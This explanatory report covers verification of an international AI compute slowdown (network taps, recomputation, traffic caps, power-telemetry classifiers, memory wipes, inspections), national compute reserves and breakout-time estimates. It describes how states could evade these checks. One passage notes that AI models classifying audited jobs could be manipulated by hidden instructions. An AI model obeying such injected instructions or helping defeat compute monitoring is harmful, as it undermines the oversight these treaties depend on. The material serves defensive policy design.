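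New security features would also take years to reach most of the world's chips. Manufacturers would have to design them, convince both governments that the features had no hidden purpose, and then replace or outnumber the existing stock. If the stock kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, older chips would still supply a third of all compute a year after the new ones appeared.

Devices separate from the AI chips are easier to trust because they can be much simpler. The two states could test them together, or make them together in a factory that uses older technology. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months.

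### From network tap to recomputation

Cankaya's system uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The operator groups its machines into units, such as a few hundred AI chips that together serve a model, and blocks every connection that does not pass through a tap. A customer's request would then go through these steps.

1. The request enters the unit and the answer leaves it. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic, which is a short string calculated from the data. Changing even one letter of the data changes the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash alone.
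2. The tap sends out only the hashes. A glass splitter in the optical cable gives both states the same signal. The operator calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
3. The operator keeps the original data and writes a list of what each stretch of traffic contained. It can't change the data later without contradicting the hashes.
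4. The inspecting state chooses some hashes at random, perhaps months afterwards. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure auditing room inside its own data center.
5. At least three small clusters in the room check the data against the hashes. One state trusts the first cluster, the other state trusts the second, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster reruns the declared model on the recorded request and compares the answers. Software then checks whether the job complied with the agreement.
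6. The clusters release a verdict only if they agree. If they find no violation, they might disclose only which hashes they checked.

The two states don't need a processor that both trust. They both have to inspect the splitters and one-way optical links, but these contain no programmable parts. Each state's cluster can use commercial AI chips that the state doesn't fully trust. A small, secure computer gives those chips the customer's request without the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip has to do the calculation instead of copying the answer.

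Recomputation may not reproduce an output exactly, because computers round after each addition and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The order depends partly on how many requests the chips process together. Cankaya would have the operator record the number of requests, along with the model, chip type, software and how the work was divided between chips. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce the outputs of a model with 4 billion parameters exactly, but frontier models are far larger.

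Random sampling keeps the cost down, as it does when inspectors check chip registries. A state that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to escape detection every time. If each secret job had a 5% chance of exposure, a state that ran 50 of them would have a 92% chance of being caught at least once.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing its private data, could eventually replace the auditing room. In an experiment that Cankaya cites, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, an inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules, even in a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. The same assurance for a model 100 times larger would take about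 ten times as many GPUs. Current proofs also do not reproduce the rounding in AI chips, so they can't yet confirm an answer exactly.

### What the taps could miss

An operator could try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years. A ten-kilobyte summary of a research experiment's results would take 80 seconds, although the operator would also have to get the experiment's code into the unit unnoticed. Taps are therefore better suited to detecting the secret training of large models than to enforcing a limit on research.

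Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange much more data. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data center would add less than 0.01% to its cost, which is less than $1 million for a $10 billion data center. Taps on the faster cables inside would add about 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million, and would probably still record only random samples. These figures exclude the auditing room and the guards.

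Another problem with a share cap is that someone has to decide which jobs count as capabilities R&D. In a domestic audit, reviewers can question the researchers. In Cankaya's system, software in the auditing room would have to classify jobs from the recorded data, possibly with the help of AI models that a cheat could try to manipulate with hidden instructions. Cankaya expects that verifying only the split between training and inference would not rule out secret AI development. A treaty with simpler rules could still use that split, which inspectors can check without reading anyone's code.

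### Limiting the data that leaves small groups of chips

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the startup Lucid Computing, proposes dividing data centers into pods just large enough to serve an existing frontier model, such as a rack of 72 GPUs, and capping each pod's traffic at 125 megabytes a second in each direction. Lucid estimates that a busy pod serving customers needs to receive at most about 60 megabytes a second, even with many images, so the cap would hardly affect it.

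The cap would make it very slow to train a model that doesn't fit in one pod. Lucid considers a secret attempt to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times its estimate of the current frontier. Training would need the memory of at least 16 pods, and each token would require 30 transfers of about 32 kilobytes between them, about one megabyte in total. The cap would reduce each pod's share of the work from 12,000 tokens a second to about 127, a 94-fold slowdown.

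Lucid adds a router that sends incoming data to pods at random. Only about one pod in 16 would hold the part of the model that a given piece of data was meant for, so each transfer would take about 16 attempts. That makes training roughly 1,500 times slower. Even if the cheat compressed the data fourfold, training would be more than 370 times slower. At that rate, 720,000 GPUs would need about four years for a training run that 32,000 unrestricted GPUs could finish in three months.

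These estimates come from an analysis that Lucid had Anthropic's Claude produce, and nobody has tested them on real hardware. If the operator could choose which pods shared a router, the slowdown might fall to about 25-fold, so Lucid wants auditors to supervise the random assignment of pods to routers and change it periodically.

The method does not prevent training within a single pod. By Lucid's figures, one pod's fast memory could hold a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters during training, more than twice the size of DeepSeek-V3. An operator could also fine-tune existing models or run small experiments. Traffic limits would therefore suit a ban on larger models better than a cap on all capabilities R&D.

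The main advantage is that the inspecting state does not have to see any weights or customer data. The burden falls mostly on developers, who would have to move web searches, code execution and other tools outside the pods. Random routing might also slow the service when many customers are using it.

### Recognising training from power and temperature

A chip's physical behaviour also gives clues about what it is being used for. Answering a question takes only a forward pass through the model. Training also requires a backward pass to calculate how the weights should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training a model on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as just running the model on it.

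Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could recognise this difference. They recorded nine readings a second from Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. These readings contain no direct information about the model or its data, and collecting them did not measurably slow the chips. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, covering training, inference and other work such as video processing, and then trained a classifier to label each 30-second period as training or not.

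The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs were secret training, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 300 other jobs. A flag could therefore justify a closer look, but it would not prove a violation.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training using 20 families of methods and retrained the classifier after each round. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training data. Average accuracy on the unseen disguises was 92.2%. Accuracy was lowest, ranging from 43% to 87%, on disguises that the researchers designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier's internal workings. A state might obtain that knowledge by spying on the inspectors.

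Disguised training across several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging because frontier training uses many GPUs, but the largest machines in the study had only eight, while a frontier cluster can have 100,000. The study also tested only Nvidia chips, so the results may not apply to Huawei's.

More seriously, the operator could falsify the readings, which would make the classifier's accuracy irrelevant. Rahman and Tajdari say each chip would need tamper-resistant readings, a secure key to sign them and a way to prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. This is less of a problem for a cloud company monitoring its customers, because the customers don't control the hardware. A state inspecting a rival's own data center would need to trust security features in the chips or install separate power meters.

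A classifier that recognises training could help to enforce a limit on training, but it could miss much of the research done under a 15% cap on capabilities R&D, because a state could do that research with inference.

### Wiping memory

An operator might leave a half-trained model or other secret data in a machine and keep working with it between checks. Inspectors could prevent this by making the operator fill the machine's entire memory with specified numbers, then asking for the numbers at random locations. If the operator had kept other data there, the machine would have to recalculate the missing numbers, which would delay its answer.

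*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes early tests that allowed one millisecond for each answer. The test machine's processor could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation in that time, but recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536 steps. A correct answer on time would therefore show that the number was already in memory.

Amodo tested the method on a machine with Nvidia H200s and scaled the results to one compute tray of a newer GB200 system. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Disks are far slower. Writing to a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, so wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours.

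These figures are corrected because Amodo's original analysis omitted part of the security requirement. Nobody wiped a whole rack in the test. The claim that more than 100 terabytes in a rack would remain unwiped is some readers' interpretation of Amodo's estimates, not a measurement. Amodo expects that a stripped-down operating system could reduce the unwipeable memory to less than one gibibyte, but it still has to fit the GPU drivers into that system.

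Wiping a machine daily would take up 3% of its time if each wipe took 43 minutes, and all of its time if each took 24 hours. Amodo plans to test writing to several disks at once and to study data centers that keep storage separate from the compute trays. If the trays had no disks, inspectors would need to wipe only the working memory, though they would still have to control what the machines loaded from outside.

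### What exists and how long the rest would take

Companies already sell most of the basic parts for network taps. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Rice University researchers built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but nobody has made the simpler, fixed version that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

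Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilots under way in mid-2026. Amodo was building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid was running a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. The field is still small, with more than 100 researchers and engineers attending a workshop on the subject in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

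| Method | Status | Estimated cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | Little preparation |
| Security features in chips | Some on sale | Years for new features |
| Taps on outside cables | Parts on sale, secure version in design | Less than 0.01% of the data center's cost |
| Taps on inside cables | Design | 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's cost |
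| Recomputation | Pilot | Target of weeks or months, at under 10% of the hardware's cost |
| Traffic limits | Design, with a test planned | Developers have to change how they serve models |
| Power and temperature readings | Working classifier | No measurable slowdown, but needs tamper-proof readings |
| Memory wiping | Laboratory test | 43 minutes without disks, more than 24 hours with them |

Cankaya's recomputation figures are design goals rather than results. Even if engineers met them, the two governments would have to agree on the design, inspect each other's equipment and install it at every large site. The five years that Harack and colleagues allow therefore seems a more realistic basis for a treaty than a few months, although political pressure could shorten that period.

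### Switching chips off

If a crisis came before these methods were ready, the two states could shut chips down. Inspectors would not need to know what a job was for, because no jobs would be running. They could disconnect the power, seal the switches and install cameras and meters. The operator could wipe its machines before the inspectors arrived, so the inspectors would learn very little.

Power readings make chip use easy to check at a large site. If a meter could detect 1% of the normal power draw of 100,000 H100s, the operator could secretly run at most about 1,000 chips.

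A partial shutdown is easiest to verify if the operator closes whole buildings. If it switched off half the racks in every building, inspectors would need regular access to rooms where the other half was still running. With either method, the remaining chips could all be used for capabilities R&D, which is why the AI Futures Project expects that a joint pause without preparation would idle most GPUs.

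Idling that many chips would be expensive, and hospitals and businesses might lose services they depend on. A shutdown is therefore more useful as a temporary measure while other checks are installed than as a permanent arrangement. If one state switched its chips back on, the other would see it on the meters almost at once and could do the same.

### When a check fails

A check can fail even if a state hasn't cheated, because a stray particle can change a bit in memory or the software can have a bug. If innocent errors affected one check in a million and inspectors ran a million checks a day, they would see about one false alarm a day. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every alarm as a violation, but excusing them all would let a state that cheated blame its equipment.

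If the operator can't produce data that match its own hashes, it fails the check outright. If a recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, or the clusters in the auditing room produce different results, the two states investigate. Cankaya would measure the normal error rate in trials before an agreement took effect. The two states would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that would have to end by attributing the problem to a fault or to cheating.

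Cankaya leaves the investigation to the negotiators. They could start by repeating the calculation on different machines and checking neighbouring records. If doubts remained, the operator could submit a longer stretch of its records to the auditing room, and then let inspectors examine the hardware. Each step needs a deadline, or a cheat could delay the process until it had finished its secret project.

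The inspected state might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation and grounds for presuming that the state is hiding something. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked North Korea for a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal gave other governments an early warning, although the request did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

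### Inspecting a suspected site

Satellite images or intelligence might point to an undeclared building. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a challenge inspection in such cases. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The inspected state can't refuse, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

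An AI agreement would have to change some of the chemical convention's inspection rules. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter the site. In that time, 100,000 H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed could complete about 39 training runs at MIRI's proposed ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP. The convention also lets the host log off computers and cover electronic equipment. Inspectors can still look for nerve gas despite this, but they could learn almost nothing about how an AI chip had been used.

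Four days is enough time to erase a computer's memory but not to hide a large data center. An agreement should therefore make it a violation to hold undeclared chips above the permitted number, whatever the chips were computing. Inspectors could then count the chips without examining the machines' contents. At a declared site, the other state would already have the hashes from the network taps, so an operator that erased the original data would fail the check.

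Governments could abuse challenge inspections to look inside military sites or disrupt a competitor. To discourage this, each state could have a fixed number of requests a year and pay for any that found nothing. For a sensitive site, the inspected state could offer other evidence instead, such as power readings showing that the building draws too little electricity to run a large cluster.

### Responding to a confirmed breach

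Negotiators should settle the penalties in advance, because governments may spend years arguing about what a violation means. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a new cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001. The two countries never resolved the dispute, and the treaty ended in 2019, five years after the accusation. An AI developer could go through several generations of models in that time.

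The operator could switch off the suspected site during an investigation. If the investigators confirmed a breach, the state could lose part of its compute allowance. To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed what the cheat expects to gain. For example, a state that could gain the use of 20,000 hidden chips, with a one-in-three chance of being caught, should stand to lose more than 60,000 declared chips as well as the hidden ones.

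The other state could also receive a temporary right to use more compute. This would compensate it for the cheating state's advantage, but would increase total compute use, which the agreement was meant to reduce. A larger cut for the cheating state would be safer if that state accepted it.

Some technical checks could also enforce a penalty, for example by switching chips off remotely. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve their use. But if a powerful state rejects the penalty, the other members can only impose sanctions or withdraw and resume their own development. They therefore need to detect a breach while they can still catch up.

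## Building a national compute reserve

A government that limits its developers' compute may still need a lot of computing power of its own in an emergency. The United States improvised such a supply during the COVID-19 pandemic and later drafted a plan for a permanent one. But most of the money now under discussion would buy chips for the military and intelligence agencies to use every day.

### The pandemic consortium and the 2021 blueprint

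In March 2020 the US government joined companies and universities in the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave scientists time on supercomputers to study the virus. By October 2021 the consortium had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops of computing power, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). If that figure refers to 64-bit arithmetic, the usual measure for supercomputers, about 9,000 to 18,000 H100s could match it. The consortium reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects, on subjects ranging from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies.

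The consortium started within a week because the National Science Foundation already had a system for reviewing proposals. But its members had no formal agreements with one another, so it could support only research that scientists would publish. This excluded private work on treatments and sensitive work such as cyber defence. The consortium also took machines away from other scientists, whose projects had to wait.

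The council's blueprint would settle these matters before the next emergency. Government laboratories, universities and cloud companies would promise computers and staff in advance to a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would not stockpile chips itself. The council compares it to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of airlines that agree to lend aircraft to the military in a crisis. A program office would write the rules for starting and ending an activation and run at least one exercise a year, while a separate federal body would approve its policies.

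The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year. The main expense is spare capacity, which the council puts at 20% of what an agency already spends on computing. A laboratory could use the extra machines in normal times if it promised to give up a much larger part of its system in an emergency. For example, a laboratory with 10,000 chips that received 2,000 more and promised to give up 6,000 when called on would gain computing time overall as long as emergencies took up less than four months a year.

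The reserve is still at the planning stage. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes a pilot office whose members include the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. The office held a tabletop exercise in December 2024 and a workshop in March 2025.

### Public research compute

Governments also pay for compute that researchers use all year. This hardware isn't an emergency reserve, but a reserve could draw on it. Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculate in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that the US programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, provides about as much computing power as 5,000 H100s. OpenAI was using about 350 times as much at the end of 2025. In 2026, senators reintroduced a bill to make the programme permanent, but Congress has not passed it, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another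 swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for California's researchers and start-ups, is even less developed. Nagar and Eaves found that SB 53, the state's AI safety law, only set up a group to study it. Europe has gone further with its EuroHPC program, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and gives researchers free time on shared supercomputers. Companies can use them too if they publish their results. China is connecting its public computing centers into a national network that would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity.

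Private companies may also provide some of this capacity. A new firm called National Compute pools chips from several cloud companies and planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to US government science, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*. It has 750 megawatts allocated and aims to reach 2 gigawatts by 2030.

Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, warn that vouchers for commercial clouds may subsidise the companies that dominate the market. Publicly owned AI clusters can also entrench monopolies, because the government has to buy the chips from the dominant chipmakers. They advise governments to protect their compute plans from industry lobbying.

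### OpenAI's letter and the $9 billion request

In a letter on 26 May 2026, OpenAI urged congressional leaders to address a shortage of what it called strategic compute. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, defines this as a "dedicated, ready supply" of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff for running the most advanced models. The capacity would be secure, government-controlled and "refreshable", meaning the government could replace old hardware. Lehane cites the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it was already in place. He doesn't propose a size, a budget or rules for use.

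OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells models, and the government would need models to run on the new chips. Maginative's *OpenAI Urges Federal Land Use for AI Infrastructure in DOE Proposal* reports that the company had also asked for long-term federal purchase agreements for compute. In 2025 it proposed a strategic reserve of the raw materials needed for AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That autumn its finance chief suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of data centers, then retracted the remark. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the company in a letter that she feared it was preparing the ground for government guarantees.

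The shortage appears to be real. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says US intelligence agencies could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the agencies had too few buildings with enough power and liquid cooling to run them. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request to address this and moved another $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner.

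The $9 billion still needed approval from Congress, and there has been no public decision on it. In June the White House requested a supplemental budget that included $12.1 billion for unexplained classified programmes, which may or may not include the chips, according to CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*. In July a House committee approved a bill that would increase spending on the intelligence agencies' access to frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Much of the intelligence budget is secret, so Congress could fund the request without announcing it.

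The Pentagon wants far more, with a proposed AI Arsenal that would put $29.5 billion into government-owned chips and hardened data centers at several sites, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts the administration's total request for government-owned AI infrastructure at $46 billion, all in a separate $350 billion package. In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026).

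President Trump has also ordered a roadmap for national security computing, including new high-security AI facilities, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum calls for a "Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside government, not of chips.

### Why chips are not like stored oil

Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but concedes that they differ. Congress created the oil reserve in 1975, after an Arab embargo, and the government stores the oil in salt caverns near the Gulf of Mexico, where it keeps well. In 2022 the government sold 180 million barrels at an average of about $95 each. It had paid an average of about $30 a barrel for its stock.

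Chips lose value quickly. Nvidia's best chip of 2020, the A100, has about an eighth of the peak speed of a newer chip equivalent to 2.5 H100s. A reserve also shrinks relative to everyone else's compute. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, a fixed reserve that started at 2% of it would fall to about 0.2% after two years.

Stored chips are also useless without a building, a power connection and trained operators. Even with immediate funding, the intelligence agencies would have had to wait for secure data centers. If a government kept 400,000 chips in a warehouse, it would own the part of the system that ages fastest but still need the parts that take longest to build.

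Oil and compute reserves also protect against different kinds of shortage. A country burns its oil, so an embargo hurts within weeks. If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan, American data centers would keep running, and the shortage would develop over years as chips failed and demand grew. A sudden compute emergency is more likely to come from a jump in demand, for example if thousands of hospitals and utilities needed to find and fix software flaws at once.

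Computing time also can't be stored, because a chip that stands idle today does no extra work tomorrow. This makes the council's comparison with the air fleet more useful than Lehane's comparison with oil. The government doesn't need to keep planes idle if it can rely on airlines to hand them over on request.

### Owned chips or priority contracts

A government has the strongest case for owning chips when it doesn't trust its suppliers. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that US national security agencies rely on AI infrastructure they do not own. Trump's memo tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on. Owning the chips solves only part of this problem, because a developer can still refuse to license its model. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the National Security Agency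 needed special White House permission to keep using an Anthropic model, regardless of whose chips it ran on.

Under a priority contract, a cloud company keeps its chips in commercial use but must turn them over to the government at short notice. The government pays a retainer plus a fee for use, and the company replaces old hardware as part of its normal business. In an emergency, every customer may need compute at the same time. Anthropic had to ration Claude at peak hours in 2026 even without an emergency. A contract therefore has to state how soon the chips must be available, how fast they must be and what the company pays if it fails to deliver. The government could also claim capacity under the Defense Production Act, but a contract lets both sides practise the handover.

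A country can use the chips it owns between emergencies. Regular use pays back some of their cost and exposes faults that would go unnoticed if they were switched off. The best routine work is easy to interrupt. A training run can save its progress and resume later, but a hospital using a model to read scans can't wait. Under a slowdown agreement, the routine work would also have to exclude capabilities R&D, or the reserve would become a way around the cut. University science and safety tests would be suitable.

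### Sites, security and the right to use it

Concentrating the reserve at one site makes it cheaper to guard and allows very large jobs, but a storm or an attack could disable all of it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, warned the council that an emergency might knock out the reserve's own machines. The mainland United States has three largely separate power grids, so sites on two of them would be a sensible minimum. Running finished models doesn't require one huge site, because a single rack can serve many frontier models.

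A reserve's security requirements depend on its use. Intelligence work needs classified buildings that never connect to the internet, and a company can't quickly convert an ordinary data center into one. But most of the university researchers who studied COVID-19 could not have entered such a building. A reserve for both intelligence work and university research would need a classified part and an open part, and the government would have to decide their sizes before construction.

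The rules for using the reserve matter as much as the hardware. Under the blueprint, applicants would have to explain how ready they were, what effect their work might have on the crisis and how they would publish the results, including data and code. These requirements suit epidemic research but not a secret cyber operation. The blueprint also lets the program office request activation for a crisis that nobody planned for. This flexibility is useful, but an official could use it to treat a rival's new AI model as an emergency. A law could reduce that risk by listing the permitted purposes, ending each activation after 60 days unless Congress renewed it, and forbidding the training of frontier models.

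### Supplying the reserve from a cut

None of these reserve plans depends on a slowdown, but a government that wanted both a cut and a reserve could use the cut to supply the reserve, by taking either chips or running time from developers.

A transfer of chips would have to be fairly large. The five US developers in Epoch AI's estimates used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 2% from each would yield only 123,000. To supply 400,000, each would have to give up 6.5%, which is about 114,000 for OpenAI and 40,000 for SpaceXAI. OpenAI rents its chips, so its cloud providers would have to hand them over, probably in return for payment. The government could take over whole data center buildings instead of moving the machines.

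Developers would want to give up their worst chips. If they met the target with A100s, the reserve would need about 1.27 million of them and roughly twice as much electricity as it would with H100s. Verifiers would have to match each chip to the registry, test its speed and confirm that the developer could no longer control it remotely. They would also have to keep checking the developer's fleet, because a developer that bought replacements would increase the world's stock of compute without reducing its own.

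If developers gave up running time instead, they would keep their chips. For a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 2% of a 30-day month's running time is 1.44 million chip-hours, the same as 2,000 chips running all month. The government could take this time as a steady supply or hold a claim to use it later. After a year, an unused claim would equal about a week of the whole fleet's running time. Using it all at once would leave no chips for customers, so the government would need to set a daily limit.

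Checking delivery would be fairly easy, because the government would have its own record of the jobs it sent and the answers it received. Checking where the hours came from would be harder. A developer could take them from serving customers and leave capabilities R&D untouched. It could also use the reserved hours for research whenever the government did not need them. An auditor would have to check the job log to detect either practice, so this method depends on the same verification of use as a share cap. A transfer of chips relies more on counting, which verifiers can do now. The transfer would also survive the collapse of the agreement, whereas developers who still held the chips could take back the hours at once.

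### What 2% of the world's chips would cost

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 2% reserve would contain 400,000. Estimates of its power use often assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100, which gives 560 megawatts. This is plausible for an efficient site, though on the low side. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, and adding 10% for cooling and electrical losses gives 1.4. An ordinary data center might add 30%, which would bring the total to about 660 megawatts.

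A new reserve would use newer chips. The table assumes that each one equals 2.5 H100s and that a rack of 72 costs $3.5 million and draws 130 kilowatts. It also assumes $31,000 per H100 including its server, $12 million per megawatt for buildings and power connections, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The prices are illustrative.

| | H100s | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 400,000 | 160,000 |
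| Power, with 10% for cooling and losses | 560 MW | 320 MW |
| Chips and servers | $12.4 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Buildings and power connections | $6.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Electricity per year at full use | $390 million | $220 million |
| Replacing a quarter of the chips each year | $3.1 billion | $1.9 billion |

With newer chips, the reserve would cost $11.6 billion to build and somewhat over $2 billion a year to keep current, not counting staff and security. Classified buildings would cost more. Replacing a quarter of the chips each year would keep the whole reserve from going out of date at once. The buildings would also need to be adaptable, because many older data centers can't cool the newest racks, which is how the intelligence agencies fell behind. The government would also need a rule for retired chips, because selling them to developers would gradually return compute that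 the cut had removed.

A priority contract could be cheaper than owning the chips. Renting 400,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour would cost $7 billion. If suppliers accepted a retainer of a tenth of that, the government would pay $700 million a year, plus about $580 million for each month of use. Owning would then be worthwhile only if the government used the reserve for roughly three months a year or more. Intelligence agencies that run models every day would easily exceed that, but a reserve for epidemics and cyberattacks might not.

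Nobody has shown that an emergency reserve needs 2% of the world's chips. Even by the more generous estimate, the COVID-19 consortium had the equivalent of about 18,000 H100s, less than a twentieth of the 400,000 in a 2% reserve. Future emergencies may need more, especially if defenders have to run frontier models over large amounts of software. But a fixed percentage is a poor way to set the reserve's size, because the reserve would grow with commercial AI even if the need didn't. Measuring how much compute each kind of emergency uses in the yearly exercises could provide a better estimate.

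### More chips in the world, and more in the state's hands

A reserve increases demand for chips if the government buys new ones. The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so an order for 400,000 would have taken about 3% of the year's supply. That share is small, but the order would come during a shortage, and a long-term purchase agreement would make it safer for chipmakers and cloud companies to expand. A reserve that took over developers' existing chips would avoid most of this effect as long as the developers could not replace them.

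The larger risk is that the reserve becomes a government AI programme. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 400,000 H100s could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in about two weeks. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion would pay for about a million H100-equivalents at the prices in the table, roughly as many as Meta's AI lab was using at the end of 2025. The stated aim of Trump's order is to accelerate military and intelligence use of AI and secure a lasting advantage over rivals. If the US government cut American companies' compute while building up its own, China would have good reason to doubt that the United States was slowing down at all.

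One partial safeguard is to count the reserve toward the country's total compute. Engineers could also make the reserve bad at training AI models by limiting the data that passes between racks, as Lucid Computing suggests for commercial data centers. The reserve could still run trained models, but some scientific simulations need fast connections, so the open part might require an exception. Foreign inspectors would have to verify that the limits were in place, and a government is unlikely to let them into its classified buildings. Joint custody with other states would give rivals better evidence of compliance, but the country would give up some control over the reserve.

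## Guarding an international compute reserve

A deep cut in AI compute could leave rival states with millions of idle chips. They could put some of these in a joint reserve for emergencies or safety research. But if the agreement failed, a state that seized the reserve could train a dangerous model much sooner than it could with its remaining chips. Neither MIRI's draft treaty nor the AI Futures Project's Plan A contains such a reserve, though both propose ways to guard chips that a party might misuse.

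### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to reach a forbidden capability. The term comes from nuclear arms control. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed two or three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and the deal aimed to extend that to at least a year.

For AI, a simple estimate is the time that one large training run would take:

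$$T = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

Here $C$ is the size of the run in FLOP, $N$ is the number of H100-equivalents, $p$ is each chip's peak speed and $u$ is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. An H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If $u$ is 40%, 100,000 chips perform $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second and would need about 145 days for a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the size of the largest runs in 2025. A million chips would need about 14 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which has about twice the peak speed, would cut these times by 60% if $u$ were 50%.

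The 2025 run size is already out of date. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. If it grew fivefold in 2026, a frontier run now takes about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

| Training run | 100,000 chips | 400,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs of 2025 | 145 days | 36 days | 14 days |
| Five times larger | 723 days | 181 days | 72 days |
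| Five times larger, after a year of better algorithms | 241 days | 60 days | 24 days |
| Five times larger, after two years of better algorithms | 80 days | 20 days | 8 days |

The last two rows assume that gains from algorithms continue at their historical rate of threefold a year. A cut in research would slow these gains, but a reserve that was safe when the parties signed could still become dangerous without adding chips. To keep the breakout time for the larger run at one year, the reserve could hold about 200,000 chips at first but only about 22,000 two years later.

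A real breakout could take longer than the formula estimates, because the state might need several runs and many experiments. It could also take less time if the state already had a strong model and only had to train it further.

$N$ has to include every chip the state could use. A country with 14 million H100-equivalents would gain little by seizing 400,000 more. But if a strict agreement had left it with only 100,000, the seizure would cut its breakout time for a 2025-sized run from 145 days to 29.

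The danger is much greater if the world keeps building data centers during the slowdown, as it does in Plan A. Forethought calculates that total compute under the plan grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

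### Three places to keep the chips

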